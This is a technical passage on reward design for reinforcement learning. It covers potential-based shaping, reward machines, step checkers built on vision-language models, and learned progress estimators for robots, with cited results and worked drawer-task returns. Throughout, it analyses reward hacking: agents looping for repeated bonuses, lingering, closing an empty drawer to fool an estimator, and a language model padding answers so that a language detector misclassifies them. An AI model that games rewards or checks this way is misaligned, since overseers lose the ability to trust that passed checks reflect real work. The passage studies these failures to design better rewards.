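The drawer task has this defect under the faulty rule that rewards a closed-looking drawer. Pushing the empty drawer shut and doing the whole task both begin and end at a potential of zero, so shaping adds nothing to either return, and the push remains the better policy. Raising the potentials to 50 or 500 would make no difference. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) derives the same limit for tasks with a goal state, showing that the incentive to end there rather than elsewhere has to come from the original reward. Potential-based shaping remedies farming,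 but the designer has to prevent skipping in the base reward.

### A first guess at the values

If shaping leaves every advantage the same, it is not obvious how it can speed up learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, answers this for *Q-learning*, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each move it adjusts the estimate towards the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state:

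Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose two learners have identical experience. One receives shaping rewards and starts with every estimate at zero. The other receives no shaping rewards and starts with its estimates at Φ(s). When the drawer first opens fully, the bracketed term is 1.98 + 0 − 0 for the shaped learner and 0 + 0.99 × 2 − 0 for the other, so it equals 1.98 for both.

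This continues throughout training. Suppose that, up to some point in training, the second learner's estimates have stayed higher than the first's by exactly Φ(s) in every state. Its bracket contains an extra γΦ(s′) from the next state and an extra −Φ(s) from the current one. These add up to the shaping reward that the first learner receives, so both learners make the same adjustment and the gap remains Φ(s). Because the gap is the same for all actions in a state, the two learners will behave identically under any rule that chooses actions by the differences between their estimates, as nearly all common rules do.

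So a fixed potential amounts to a first guess at the values. The ideal guess is the optimal value. Every state of the shaped task then has an optimal value of zero, and in a predictable environment a mistake brings a negative reward on the next move. A bad guess misleads the learner until experience corrects it. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a goal, a learner whose starting estimates are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal at all, while optimistic estimates make the time polynomial when actions have predictable effects. He recommends that a learner with a table of estimates start the table at Φ instead of using shaping. Shaping is still useful for a neural network, which has no table to fill in.

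The effect of a potential also depends on the estimates and rewards to which the designer adds it. Let Q₀ be the starting estimate for every action. The first adjustment raises an action's estimate only if

r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

A step in the right direction can fail this test because the base reward r is negative or Q₀ is high. Müller and Kudenko gave a Q-learner a perfect potential, the optimal value, on a 25 × 25 grid. The learner quickly found a good policy when its estimates started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 moves when they started at 1 or −1.

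One proposal adds a constant c to the potential of every state except the final ones. This changes each ordinary shaping reward by −(1 − γ)c without changing the order of the states. In a task with a penalty of 1 per move and γ at 0.95, a constant of −20 cancels the penalty. But the potential must still be zero at the end, so the last move of every attempt earns an extra 20, even if the learner has run out of time. In the grid task with a penalty per move, the learner in some runs with the right constant kept returning to a place where time had once run out. In the other runs it learned very quickly. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, the constant that cancelled the penalty gave the best policies.

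### Before training reaches the optimum

In practice, training stops well before the learner finds an optimal policy, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the policy it has by then. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) calls the guarantee "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement" and notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar show how much this matters on their small grids. They compared a potential based on straight-line distance with one based on the shortest path round the obstacles. The agent saw a square of either 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells. After 3 million training moves, the average success rates over ten runs were:

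| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 96% | 93% | 68% |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 76% | 61% | 93% |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 71% | 71% | 89% |

The shortest-path potential helped in the lava grids, where agents trained without shaping often failed to find the gap. The straight-line potential leads an agent up to the barrier whether or not there is a gap there, and it brought no clear benefit anywhere.

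Shaping also led more agents into lava early in training. With the wider view, 53% of attempts in the first 500,000 moves ended there, against 23% without shaping. The potential is −1 at the start and rises towards 0 at the goal, but stepping into lava ends the attempt and also sets the potential to 0. Halfway along, that step earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole attempt, dying and reaching the goal earn the same discounted shaping total, so an optimal agent has no reason to enter the lava. But an agent that has barely begun to learn responds mainly to the immediate 0.5. For a physical robot, a guarantee about the final policy would be little help if the robot broke during training.

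The 68% in the table comes from three runs that never learned and seven that did. In the failed runs, attempts that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than successful ones, because an agent at a negative potential receives a small reward for every move it spends standing still. Making the potentials positive turned that reward into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

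Positive potentials have their own drawback, since slow progress can earn a negative shaping reward. At a potential of 5 and a discount of 0.99, a move has to raise the potential by more than about 0.05 before its shaping reward is positive. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues found that the discount in F made training unstable for a simulated running humanoid. They set γ to 1 in the shaping reward alone, which gives up the strict guarantee. Earlier studies, mostly on grids and other small problems, had reported much faster learning with potentials. The humanoid learned only marginally faster with them than with ordinary shaping rewards, but its performance depended much less on the size of the shaping reward, which made the reward easier to tune.

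### Potentials over what the learner has seen

So far the potential has depended only on the current state. Many designers also want to reward exploration, but novelty depends on what the learner has seen before. Exploration bonuses are also easy to exploit. For example, a learner rewarded for observations it can't predict may stay in front of a television that changes channels at random.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) lets the potential depend on the learner's entire history h, meaning every state, action and reward so far, across all attempts. The shaping reward is again the discounted change, γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁). For the drawer, φ could be the furthest the robot has ever pulled it open, so the robot would earn a reward only when it sets a new record.

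They prove two results. The first concerns *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which an outer algorithm trains a learner to learn well across many tasks. Bonuses based on changes in a potential over the history never change which way of learning is optimal, and no other kind of bonus guarantees this. In a test, each task had two levers that paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the learner had ten pulls. A potential that counted pulls of whichever lever paid out first helped training find the best strategy sooner. When the same count was used as a direct reward, the trained learner stuck too firmly to that lever, even if it was the worse one.

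The second result covers ordinary reinforcement learning and requires a potential that is bounded and never falls. The potential does not return to zero after each attempt, because the learner keeps what it has learned. The sum over an attempt therefore includes the final potential, which depends on the policy. But a bounded potential that never falls can rise by a given amount ε only a limited number of times. After the last such rise, the bonus can favour one policy over another by less than ε, so any policy that maximises the shaped return is within ε of the true optimum. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

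In Mountain Car, Lidayan and colleagues compared three ways of using the car's distance from the bottom of the valley. When the distance was used directly as a reward, the car learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the reward. An ordinary potential based on the current distance did not change the optimal policy, but it did not help either, possibly because the car lost the reward each time it rolled back, which it must do to build up speed. With a potential based on the greatest distance so far, the car reached the goal sooner and did not learn to avoid it.

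However, a record can reward a discovery only once, and a learner may need more practice than that. The car sometimes set a new record by chance before it could reach the same height reliably, so the record was smoothed to rise more gradually. Forbes and colleagues' method, GRM, instead converts an exploration bonus into potential form and cancels what has built up by the end of each attempt. Lidayan and colleagues object that this is unsuitable for rewarding information, which keeps its value after the attempt ends.

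Designers can also revise a potential during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps revising its potential throughout training, relying on Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 result that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer applies in that case, so a changing potential is not just an initial guess at the values. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), how fast the potential can change without destabilising the learner is still an open question.

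## Rewards that remember which steps were done

Potential-based shaping stops a robot from repeating steps to collect extra reward, but whether skipping a step is penalized still depends on the task's own reward. That reward cannot penalize a skipped step if it depends only on the current scene. Suppose a camera shows a closed drawer and an empty table. The object may be in the drawer, or the robot may have knocked it behind the cabinet before closing the drawer. The picture is the same in both cases, so any reward computed from it alone is also the same.

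A sensor inside the drawer would solve this problem, because the object's position is part of the full state. But some steps can't be detected afterward, even from the full state. Suppose the designer wants the robot to test whether a half-open, empty drawer slides properly by pulling it fully open and then closing it. The drawer ends in the same position as it would if the robot had just pushed it shut. A reward based only on the current state could include a bonus for the full opening when it happens, but the final 10 could not depend on whether the robot had done it. The policy has a similar problem, because the robot encounters the half-open drawer twice and should pull the first time and push the second, but it can't tell which time it is from the position of the arm and drawer.

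The remedy is to add a record of the milestones reached so far to the state, and to use that record as an input to both the reward function and the policy.

### Reward machines

The usual form of such a record is the *reward machine*. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, refine a definition that they first gave in 2018. In its simple version, a reward machine consists of:

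- a finite set U of machine states, including a starting state u₀, and a set F of final states
- a transition function δᵤ, which gives the next machine state
- a reward function δᵣ, which gives a number

A separate *labelling function* L turns each move into a list σ of relevant facts, such as "the drawer is fully open". When an action a takes the robot from state s to s′, the machine updates as follows:

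σ = L(s, a, s′),  u′ = δᵤ(u, σ),  r = δᵣ(u, σ)

A machine for the drawer task needs three states and a final one:

| Machine state | What the camera shows | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: drawer not yet fully opened | Drawer fully open | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | Anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁: drawer has been fully opened | Object inside | u₂ | 0 |
| u₁ | Anything else | u₁ | 0 |
| u₂: object inside | Object outside again | u₁ | 0 |
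| u₂ | Drawer closed | finished | 10 |
| u₂ | Anything else | u₂ | 0 |

Under the faulty rule, pushing the empty drawer shut returned 9.1. With the machine, the same action leaves the state at u₀ and earns nothing, while completing the whole task still returns 3.7. The camera doesn't need a view into the closed drawer, because the machine has already recorded that the object went in.

The reward depends on history only through u. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that the pair (s, u) is therefore an ordinary state, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can be applied to it. The policy has to receive u as well as s, because the same s can earn different rewards depending on u.

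Because the designer wrote the machine, the algorithm can also work out what a move would have earned in every other machine state. Suppose a robot that has to bring coffee to an office wanders in without any. It earns nothing, but the algorithm can use the same moves to learn how to reach the office once the robot has coffee. Q-learning with these extra experiences still converges to an optimal policy. A variant that trains a separate policy for each stage can settle on a worse one, because its coffee-fetching policy goes to the nearest coffee machine even when using another would make the whole trip shorter.

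A finite machine has finite memory, so it can count openings only up to a fixed limit. Someone also has to write the transitions, although *ARM-FM* (2025) uses large pretrained models to produce them from a plain-language description of the task.

### What a reward on the bare state cannot express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied the limits of rewards that ignore history. They considered tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each type, they proved that there are tasks and environments for which no reward based only on the current state is correct. For a set of acceptable policies, a correct reward makes every acceptable policy optimal and every other policy worse.

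"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives the example of an agent on a grid that may move in any of four directions but must always move in the same one. No reward based only on the agent's current position and move can make all four of these policies better than every other policy.

Another example has two states with two actions in each, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. To see the problem, suppose that the agent passes through each state once. Its return is a reward for the first choice plus a discounted reward for the second. Writing V(1, 2) for the return from choosing action 1 and then action 2, it follows that

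V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(2, 2)

The two acceptable policies are on the left and the two unacceptable ones are on the right. Since the sums are equal, the acceptable policies cannot both be better than both unacceptable ones. If the state also records the first choice, the designer can solve this by rewarding a second choice that differs from the first. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that Abel and others later showed that a richer state can resolve the counterexample.

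The theorem shows only that such tasks exist, not that they are common in practice. But when Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random for environments with a handful of states, they found such tasks in nearly every setting. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that, for any finite environment and task, either constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) goes beyond counterexamples and derives necessary and sufficient conditions for rankings of policies.

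### More than one valid order

A record can also be too strict. The drawer machine requires a full opening, even if the object fits into the half-open drawer and the designer does not care how far it opens. An extra transition from u₀ to u₂, taken when the object is inside, makes the full opening optional.

A robot that has to put away a cup and a spoon may start with either, but both must be in the drawer before it closes. The designer then needs a *partial order*, which states only the constraints that matter. A machine can allow both sequences with four records: neither object put away, only the cup, only the spoon, or both. Ten objects can be put away in about 3.6 million orders, but the machine needs only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, records if nothing later depends on the order.

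Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, generate reward machines automatically from a list of high-level actions and what each requires and changes. In one of their tasks, an agent can build a bridge from wood and iron in a factory or from wood and grass in a toolshed, collecting the materials in either order. They prove that the best policy under a machine that accepts every valid plan is at least as good as the best under a machine built from one partial order, which is at least as good as the best under one fixed sequence. The proof is short because the more permissive machine accepts everything the stricter one does.

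The permissive machine slows learning. On three tasks in a simplified Minecraft, agents using it ended with the highest rewards but took longest to reach them. On one map, where the agent needed either gold or a gem, the permissive agent went for the gem and finished in 60 steps. An agent restricted to reaching the gold by a rope bridge took 63, and one restricted to an iron bridge had still not reached it after 10 million training steps. The number of plans can also grow exponentially with the number of actions. The machine accepts only routes that the list of actions can describe, so if the list leaves out grass, the agent gets no reward for a rope bridge.

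### Bonuses, undoing and lingering

So far, the drawer machine gives a reward only at the end, which prevents skipping steps but does not help an untrained robot find its first success. To guide it there, the designer can attach a bonus to each transition. A bonus of 2 on the transition from u₀ to u₁ can be earned only once, because no transition leads back to u₀. The robot that opened and closed the drawer for 500 moves now collects 2, instead of the 50 it collected under the simple opening bonus.

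Rewarding the insertion of the object is harder, because the machine goes back from u₂ to u₁ when the object comes out. If every insertion earns a bonus of 4, then, as under the faulty rule, moving the object in and out until time runs out gives a higher return (6.6) than finishing promptly (5.9). If only the first insertion earns the bonus, the same loop gives a return of 2.2, so finishing is better.

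The machine should return to an earlier state when a step is undone. Otherwise, if the object fell out and rolled behind the cabinet, the machine would still be in u₂, and the robot would earn the full 10 for closing an empty drawer. The record of rewards already given should not be reset, so the machine has to store it separately from the record of progress. A drawback is that a robot that drops the object earns nothing for putting it back until it finishes the task. The alternative is to subtract reward when a step is undone, as a potential over the machine's states does.

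Rewards within a step can cause a different problem. Suppose the robot earns 0.5 on every move while it holds the object above the drawer, and this payment stops once the object is inside. At a discount of 0.99, holding on forever is worth

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99² + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

Let X be the transition bonus plus the discounted value of what follows. If the robot waits one more move before moving on, it gets 0.5 + 0.99X, so moving on at once is better only if X is greater than 50. The final reward of 10 is far too small to reach that, so the transition bonus would have to supply at least 40 or so. A time limit barely helps, because the robot can hold the object until just before the limit and then collect the bonus.

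At a discount of 0.8, the threshold falls to 2.5. The designer can also avoid the problem by rewarding improvement within the step, so that the agent earns nothing by holding still. Very large bonuses create another problem, because they raise the reward for passing a milestone check that the agent should have failed.

### When the milestone check is wrong

A simulator can report exactly where the object is, but outside a simulator the labelling function is often an image model that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly accepts an unfinished step 1% of the time. In 100 independent tries, the probability of at least one wrong acceptance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If it checks each of 500 moves, the probability is 99.3%.

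Wrong rejections matter less if the robot can try again. A check that rejects a finished step 20% of the time will reject it five times in a row only about once in 3,000 cases. But a wrong acceptance marks the step as done and gives the bonus, and training then makes the moves that led to it more likely.

Requiring two acceptances in a row would reduce the 63% to about 1% only if the errors were independent, and they usually aren't. A model that mistakes one view of the drawer for a finished step will probably make the same mistake on the next, nearly identical frame. Reinforcement learning also steers the robot towards whatever views the model gets wrong, so an error rate measured on ordinary recordings can be much too low.

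In experiments, false positives in the reward have done more harm than false negatives. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) deliberately corrupted a correct reward and found that learning got sharply worse as false positives increased, while false negatives did much less harm. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the same in three games in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They trained agents with rewards from vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The reward measured how similar an agent's behaviour was to a written instruction, and it stayed high when the agent did only part of the instruction or did the parts in the wrong order. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to fetch a key, agents were rewarded even for falling off cliffs. Agents trained on these rewards scored 41% and 49% below an agent driven purely by exploration, and also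 scored below one that had only the game's own sparse reward.

Huang and colleagues then paid a single reward per instruction, and only when the similarity passed a high threshold. They also reduced the reward for any instruction that the model marked as fulfilled suspiciously often. Scores rose by 67% with one reward model and 22% with the other, although the results in one game were mixed. They acknowledge that their very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm of false positives. For robots, *VLAW* (2026) reports that a vision-language model too often classified failed attempts as successes. Counting an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives in 40 hand-labelled attempts.

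A check can also be too strict, since a robot cannot learn a step if the check never accepts it as complete. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker rejected every correct answer written in English. The model Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual, but later. Another model, OLMo, added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. But if a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the model gets no signal to learn from in that subject.

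### RoboStep

Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStep*, combine most of these ideas in a system for training simulated robot arms. The record is a *step index* z, which starts at 0 and rises by one each time the robot completes a step, so the system is a reward machine in a straight line. Before training, a large model, GPT-5.5, divides the task into steps and writes a reward function for each. During training, a smaller vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, looks at images from the start of the attempt and the present moment and judges whether the current step is complete. It can answer success, failure or unknown, and only success advances the index. The reward for a move is

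rₜ = D_z + b_z eₜ + Pₜ

D_z is the dense reward for the current step, based mainly on the change in local progress. The agent receives the bonus b_z once, on the move when the check accepts the step and eₜ is 1. Pₜ covers safety terms that apply throughout.

D_z can also reward keeping a condition true, such as holding an object, so the lingering problem can arise. A task in which the robot pushes an object with a stick uses a discount of 0.99 and bonuses of 16, 70, 230 and 320. A peg-insertion task uses a discount of 0.8 and bonuses from 0.2 to 1. Ignoring later rewards, a bonus of 16 in the first task outweighs a lingering reward of up to 0.16 per move, and a bonus of 0.2 in the second outweighs one of up to 0.04. The tasks' reward scales also differ, so the discount may not explain the whole gap between their bonuses.

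To test whether the step record helps, Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 18 tasks from three sets: Meta-World and ManiSkill, which mostly involve rigid objects and mechanisms, and SoftGym, which involves cloth, rope and water. Exact rules with access to the simulator judged the steps. One reward used the step index to activate one dense reward at a time. The other kept all the dense rewards active at once and paid no bonuses. The average success rates were:

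| Reward | Policy sees the step index | Policy does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, with bonuses | 67.8% | 46.9% |
| All dense rewards at once | 42.8% | 40.2% |

Most of the gain appears only when the policy can see the index. On Meta-World, the stepwise reward scored 46.4% against 53.0% for the all-at-once reward when the policy could not see the index, and 92.2% against 62.9% when it could. The theory of reward machines predicts this, because a reward that switches with a hidden record is hard to learn from. The experiment does not separate the effect of activating one reward at a time from that of the bonuses, since the all-at-once reward lacked both.

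A larger comparison covered 75 tasks, now with the vision-language model judging the steps. Zhang and colleagues compared it with five models that look at images and give a single score for progress on the whole task:

| Reward | Meta-World (50 tasks) | ManiSkill (19) | SoftGym (6) | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboStep, exact rules judge steps | 68.3% | 42.6% | 31.2% | 58.8% |
| RoboStep, vision-language model judges steps | 53.5% | 40.3% | 38.3% | 49.0% |
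| Best overall progress score | 16.3% | 1.6% | 6.7% | 11.8% |
| Reward only for each completed step | 16.5% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 11.8% |
| Reward only at the end | 7.5% | 3.2% | 37.2% | 8.8% |

The model did better than the exact rules on cloth, rope and water, where it is hard to define a finished fold or a successful pour by distances and positions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are more useful for verifying steps than for scoring progress. But the gap between 49.0% and 11.8% overstates the benefit of verifying steps, because RoboStep's dense rewards use exact positions from the simulator, while the progress models work from images. GPT-5.5 could also revise a weak reward in up to five rounds. Rewarding completed steps without the dense rewards did no better than the best progress score, so the dense rewards must account for much of the advantage.

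The verifier also relied on the simulator. In the main experiments, the system queried the model only after a rule that reads the simulator's state had found that a step might be complete. When Zhang and colleagues queried the model at fixed intervals instead, success on the ten Meta-World tasks from the ablation was 12.7% with a query every 16 moves and 31.4% with one every 128, compared with 92.2% for exact rules. More frequent queries give the model more chances to wrongly accept a step, which probably explains the difference between the intervals, although nobody labelled the individual errors.

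They also replaced the model with an artificial checker whose error rates they could set. On three Meta-World tasks, the success rate was 94.0% with no checker errors, 66.0% when the checker rejected 30% of finished steps, and 21.8% when it accepted 30% of unfinished ones. Real models accepted unfinished steps more often than that. On two of these tasks, Qwen3.5-9B accepted 80% and 83% of them, and policies trained with it succeeded in 26% and 0% of attempts. Four other models from the same family accepted between 39% and 90%. Larger models were not consistently better. Success did not closely follow the error rates, but each policy result comes from a single training run.

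The method worked well on longer tasks when exact rules determined whether each step was complete. A robot that had to carry one object to ten places in turn, a task of 30 steps, completed the whole sequence in 94.1% of attempts. Without the step index, stepwise rewards or bonuses, the robot always got the object to one place but never to two.

In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when a finished step is undone. They took four policies trained without such setbacks and disturbed them mid-task. In two tasks they put the object the robot was holding back down, and in the other two they moved the target 16 centimetres. Every three moves, the vision-language model compared the current image with one from before the disturbance, and it could lower the step index but not raise it. The policies did not change.

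With this rollback, the robots recovered and finished the task in 152 of 200 attempts, compared with 3 when the index stayed where it was and 153 when they were given the correct step. The model lowered the index within ten moves in 199 attempts, and to exactly the right step in 165. So the policies already had the skills to recover and needed only a correct record of where they were in the task. Every attempt included a disturbance, so the test does not measure how often the model would lower the index unnecessarily. The index never went down during training, so these policies could not have learned to drop an object and pick it up again for a second bonus.

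## Learned estimates of progress in robots

The dense rewards that Zhang and colleagues used in RoboStep need exact object positions, which are available from a simulator but not from a camera. For real robots, designers often train a *progress estimator*, a model that takes observations as input and outputs how far along the task is, usually as a number from 0 to 1.

Training a progress estimator requires a target for every image, and scoring thousands of frames by hand is slow, so most designers base the targets on elapsed time. In a successful demonstration of T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so a frame a quarter of the way through is labeled 25% complete. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained an estimator this way on about five demonstrations per task plus a large public collection of robot videos. The estimator also takes a written instruction as input, and they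 trained it to output 0 when the instruction belongs to a different video. They marked the first frame but gave the estimator no other frame numbers, because a network that receives them can predict progress from the numbers alone and ignore the images.

Designs vary a good deal. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, survey them by what the estimator receives and what it outputs:

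| Design choice | Option | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One image | The same scene can have different histories |
| Input | A series of frames | Long series are hard to process during a task |
| Input | Two images to compare | Errors build up when many comparisons are added |
| Input | The simulator's state | Real robots rarely have it |
| Output | A score for the current state | The scale may not match real progress |
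| Output | The change between two moments | It has to be added up to give total progress |
| Output | A ranking of states or attempts | It has to be converted into a number |
| Output | A program that computes the reward | It works only if the program can read the relevant facts |

Some designers ask a general vision-language model whether the task looks complete instead of training an estimator. According to the survey, a better policy doesn't prove that the estimator is accurate, since a crude estimate can still help a robot learn.

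### What the clock gets wrong

Clock labels, which give the fraction of a demonstration's time that has elapsed, are reliable measures of progress only if every demonstration advances at the same steady rate. In *Progress Predicts Policy* (2026), a robot has to straighten a doll. Demonstrations that need only a push last about 17 seconds, and those that also need a flip last about 28. Ten seconds before the end, the doll could be in the same pose in both, but the frame would be labelled 0.41 in the shorter demonstration and 0.64 in the longer one. For this task, the designers switched to labelling each frame with the time remaining.

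Clock labels also never fall. *UR-VC* (2026) describes a case where a robot's grip slipped and put wrinkles back into a cloth, but the label kept rising. After the paper's method corrected such labels, 13.4% of frames showed a loss of progress over a window of about 1.7 seconds. The corrected labels still had a correlation of 0.98 with the clock, so close agreement with time is a poor test of whether an estimator detects setbacks. Similarly, all the trained models compared in *ProgressFlip* (2026) put frames in nearly the right order, but one of them did not detect the moments when a robot failed and recovered.

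ReWiND creates artificial setbacks by playing part of a video backwards. If the video reverses just after the robot grasps a cup, the robot seems to drop it, and the progress labels decrease. This requires no extra footage, but reversing a successful attempt can't show failures that leave the scene in a new state, such as a cup rolling under the table.

Other designers label real mistakes. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026), the target progress value falls during a mistake, no faster than it was rising before, and then rises again. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead resets progress on the current subtask to zero when it fails and keeps the credit for earlier subtasks. In a model airplane task with nine subtasks, a robot halfway through the seventh has a progress of 6.5/9, which falls to 6/9 if it drops the screw. Annotators mark only where subtasks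 end and where the work goes badly. This took them 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 for scoring progress directly.

Both rules require a figure for how much progress a mistake destroys, and there is often no good way to choose one. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by labelling only the direction of change. Clean successes still get clock labels, which fix the scale. For other attempts, annotators mark where progress stalled, fell or recovered, and training penalises estimates that contradict these marks. Suppose the estimate is 0.60 before a robot drops a cup and 0.65 after it picks the cup up again. With a margin of 0.05, the estimate while the cup is down should be at most 0.55. If the model outputs 0.62, the penalty is the square of the excess, 0.07² = 0.0049.

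They compared three versions of the estimator. The recognition rates below come from 46 failed attempts in which the robot lost progress and never regained it, and the ranges from 103 attempts of all kinds that they had held out of training:

| Training labels | Drops in progress recognised | Average range of estimates within an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 41.6% | 0.593 |
| Direction of change only | 58.9% | 0.002 |
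| Both | 54.5% | 0.510 |

Direction labels alone gave the best recognition, but all the estimates fell within a range too small to guide a robot. With both kinds of label, policies learned much faster on four test tasks, with success averaging 36.7% over all of training, compared with 19.6% for clock labels alone. The combined estimator still missed nearly half of the drops.

### Why training makes the errors worse

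A policy in training does things that no demonstrator did, such as pushing objects off the table, grasping them by the wrong end or waving an empty gripper over the drawer. *PROGRESSOR* (2024) points out that an estimator trained only on expert videos does not reflect the real progress of such attempts. Some of its estimates will be too low and others too high. The policy learns to avoid behavior that is scored too low and repeat behavior that is scored too high, so the errors it encounters increasingly overstate its progress.

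Training on learned rewards can make a robot worse at its tasks. Chen and colleagues, who built the RoboLongR system, also trained policies on rewards from LIV, a general model that matches images to text. Average success over 18 tasks fell from 7.8% after imitation learning to 2.9% after training on LIV's rewards.

### RoboLongR: demonstrations in the wrong order

Clock labels can also teach an estimator that a closed drawer means success, because in every successful demonstration the object goes in before the drawer closes. Chen and colleagues tested ReWiND's estimator on 180 pairs of videos, each containing a correct demonstration and a copy with two stages swapped. The estimator scored the correct version higher in 55% of pairs, little better than the 50% expected by chance.

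RoboLongR trains its estimator on such copies. It divides each demonstration into segments and, half the time, adds a copy with two neighbouring segments swapped. For the drawer, the copy might show opening, then closing, then inserting the object. The target is normal up to the first misplaced segment and zero from then on. Initially, the normal target at frame t of T is (t/T)². If the drawer is fully open at frame 30 of 100, the target has reached 0.09. In the copy, it drops to 0 as the drawer starts to close and stays there while the robot handles the object.

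A network could pass this test by detecting the cut in the video instead of the wrong order. Chen and colleagues therefore also replace some stages with the same stage from another demonstration, which adds cuts without changing the order or the targets. They concede that the two kinds of cut don't match exactly. In a second round of training, they move the segment boundaries to where the curve of predicted progress bends sharply and use rescaled predictions from the first round as new targets.

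The estimator must also account for whether the object went into the drawer, even when the drawer hides it. It uses up to 100 past frames and a *recurrent memory*, a running summary of the attempt, for anything earlier. Nobody can read this memory to check which steps it has recorded, as they can with the step index in RoboStep.

A third mechanism corrects the estimator while the policy trains. It flags any failed attempt whose progress estimate exceeded 0.65 at any point. After three flagged attempts in a row at the same task, the system adjusts the estimator once to lower its scores for every frame in those attempts.

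Chen and colleagues tested policies on 18 long simulated tasks. The estimator had never trained on these tasks, but each policy started by imitating 20 demonstrations of its own task. The average success rates were:

| Training | All 18 tasks | 9 tasks with a strict order | 9 tasks with a flexible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.8% | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Reward only at the end | 6.8% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
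| ReWiND | 22.6% | 23.6% | 21.6% |
| RoboLongR | 31.8% | 37.8% | 25.9% |

On the drawer task, RoboLongR reached 49.3% and ReWiND 34.0%. Removing the shuffled copies reduced RoboLongR's average to 24.3%, close to ReWiND's, while removing either the correction or the recurrent memory lowered it by only about three points. The estimator ranked the correct version higher in 90% of the 180 pairs, although some of the swaps were of the same kind used in its training.

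On four tasks with a real robot arm, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials (57.5%) and ReWiND in 10 (25%). When the task was to store an object in a drawer, RoboLongR succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and ReWiND in 2. With only ten trials per task, the results for each task are imprecise, but the overall gap is too large to dismiss as chance.

The method has drawbacks, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Shuffling treats the demonstrated order as the only valid one. If a demonstration shows the robot putting away a cup and then a spoon, a shuffled copy that shows the spoon first is still a good attempt, but its target falls to zero. This may partly explain why RoboLongR led ReWiND by 14.2 points on the strictly ordered tasks but by 4.2 on the flexible ones, though a smaller gain was to be expected anyway because order matters less in the flexible tasks.

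The correction is imprecise as well. If a robot opens a drawer, puts the object in and then fails three times to close the drawer, the correction lowers the scores for opening and inserting along with the rest, because a failure signal at the end doesn't show which step went wrong. The correction also uses none of the original demonstrations, so repeated corrections can make the estimator drift.

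### Paying the level or paying the change

A designer can turn the same estimate into very different rewards. RoboLongR pays its level, meaning that the robot receives the current estimate as its reward on every move. Event2Reward pays its change. If p is the estimate before a move and p′ the estimate after it, the robot receives

task reward + γp′ − p

which treats the estimate as a potential.

Suppose the estimate for the drawer task is 0 at the start, 0.3 once the drawer is fully open, 0.8 once the object is inside and 1 when the drawer closes on it. One robot reaches these points on moves 10, 60 and 100. A second does the same until move 60, then holds the drawer slightly open until time runs out on move 500. A third pushes the empty drawer shut on move 10, and the estimator wrongly outputs 0.9 from then on. With a discount of 0.99, and the estimate set to zero at the end of each attempt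 in the last column, the returns are:

| Attempt | Level of progress on every move | Change in progress, plus 10 for real success |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes on move 100 | 25.8 | 3.7 |
| Stops just short of finishing | 54.5 | 0 |
| Closes the empty drawer and fools the estimator | 81.6 | 0 |

Finishing is the worst of the three under the first rule, because success ends the attempt and stops the rewards. Adding 10 for success would raise the first robot's return only to 29.5. With plenty of time left, keeping the estimate at p is worth about 100p, while finishing on the next move is worth 1. The robot therefore gains by waiting whenever the estimate is above about 0.01, even if the estimator is perfectly accurate.

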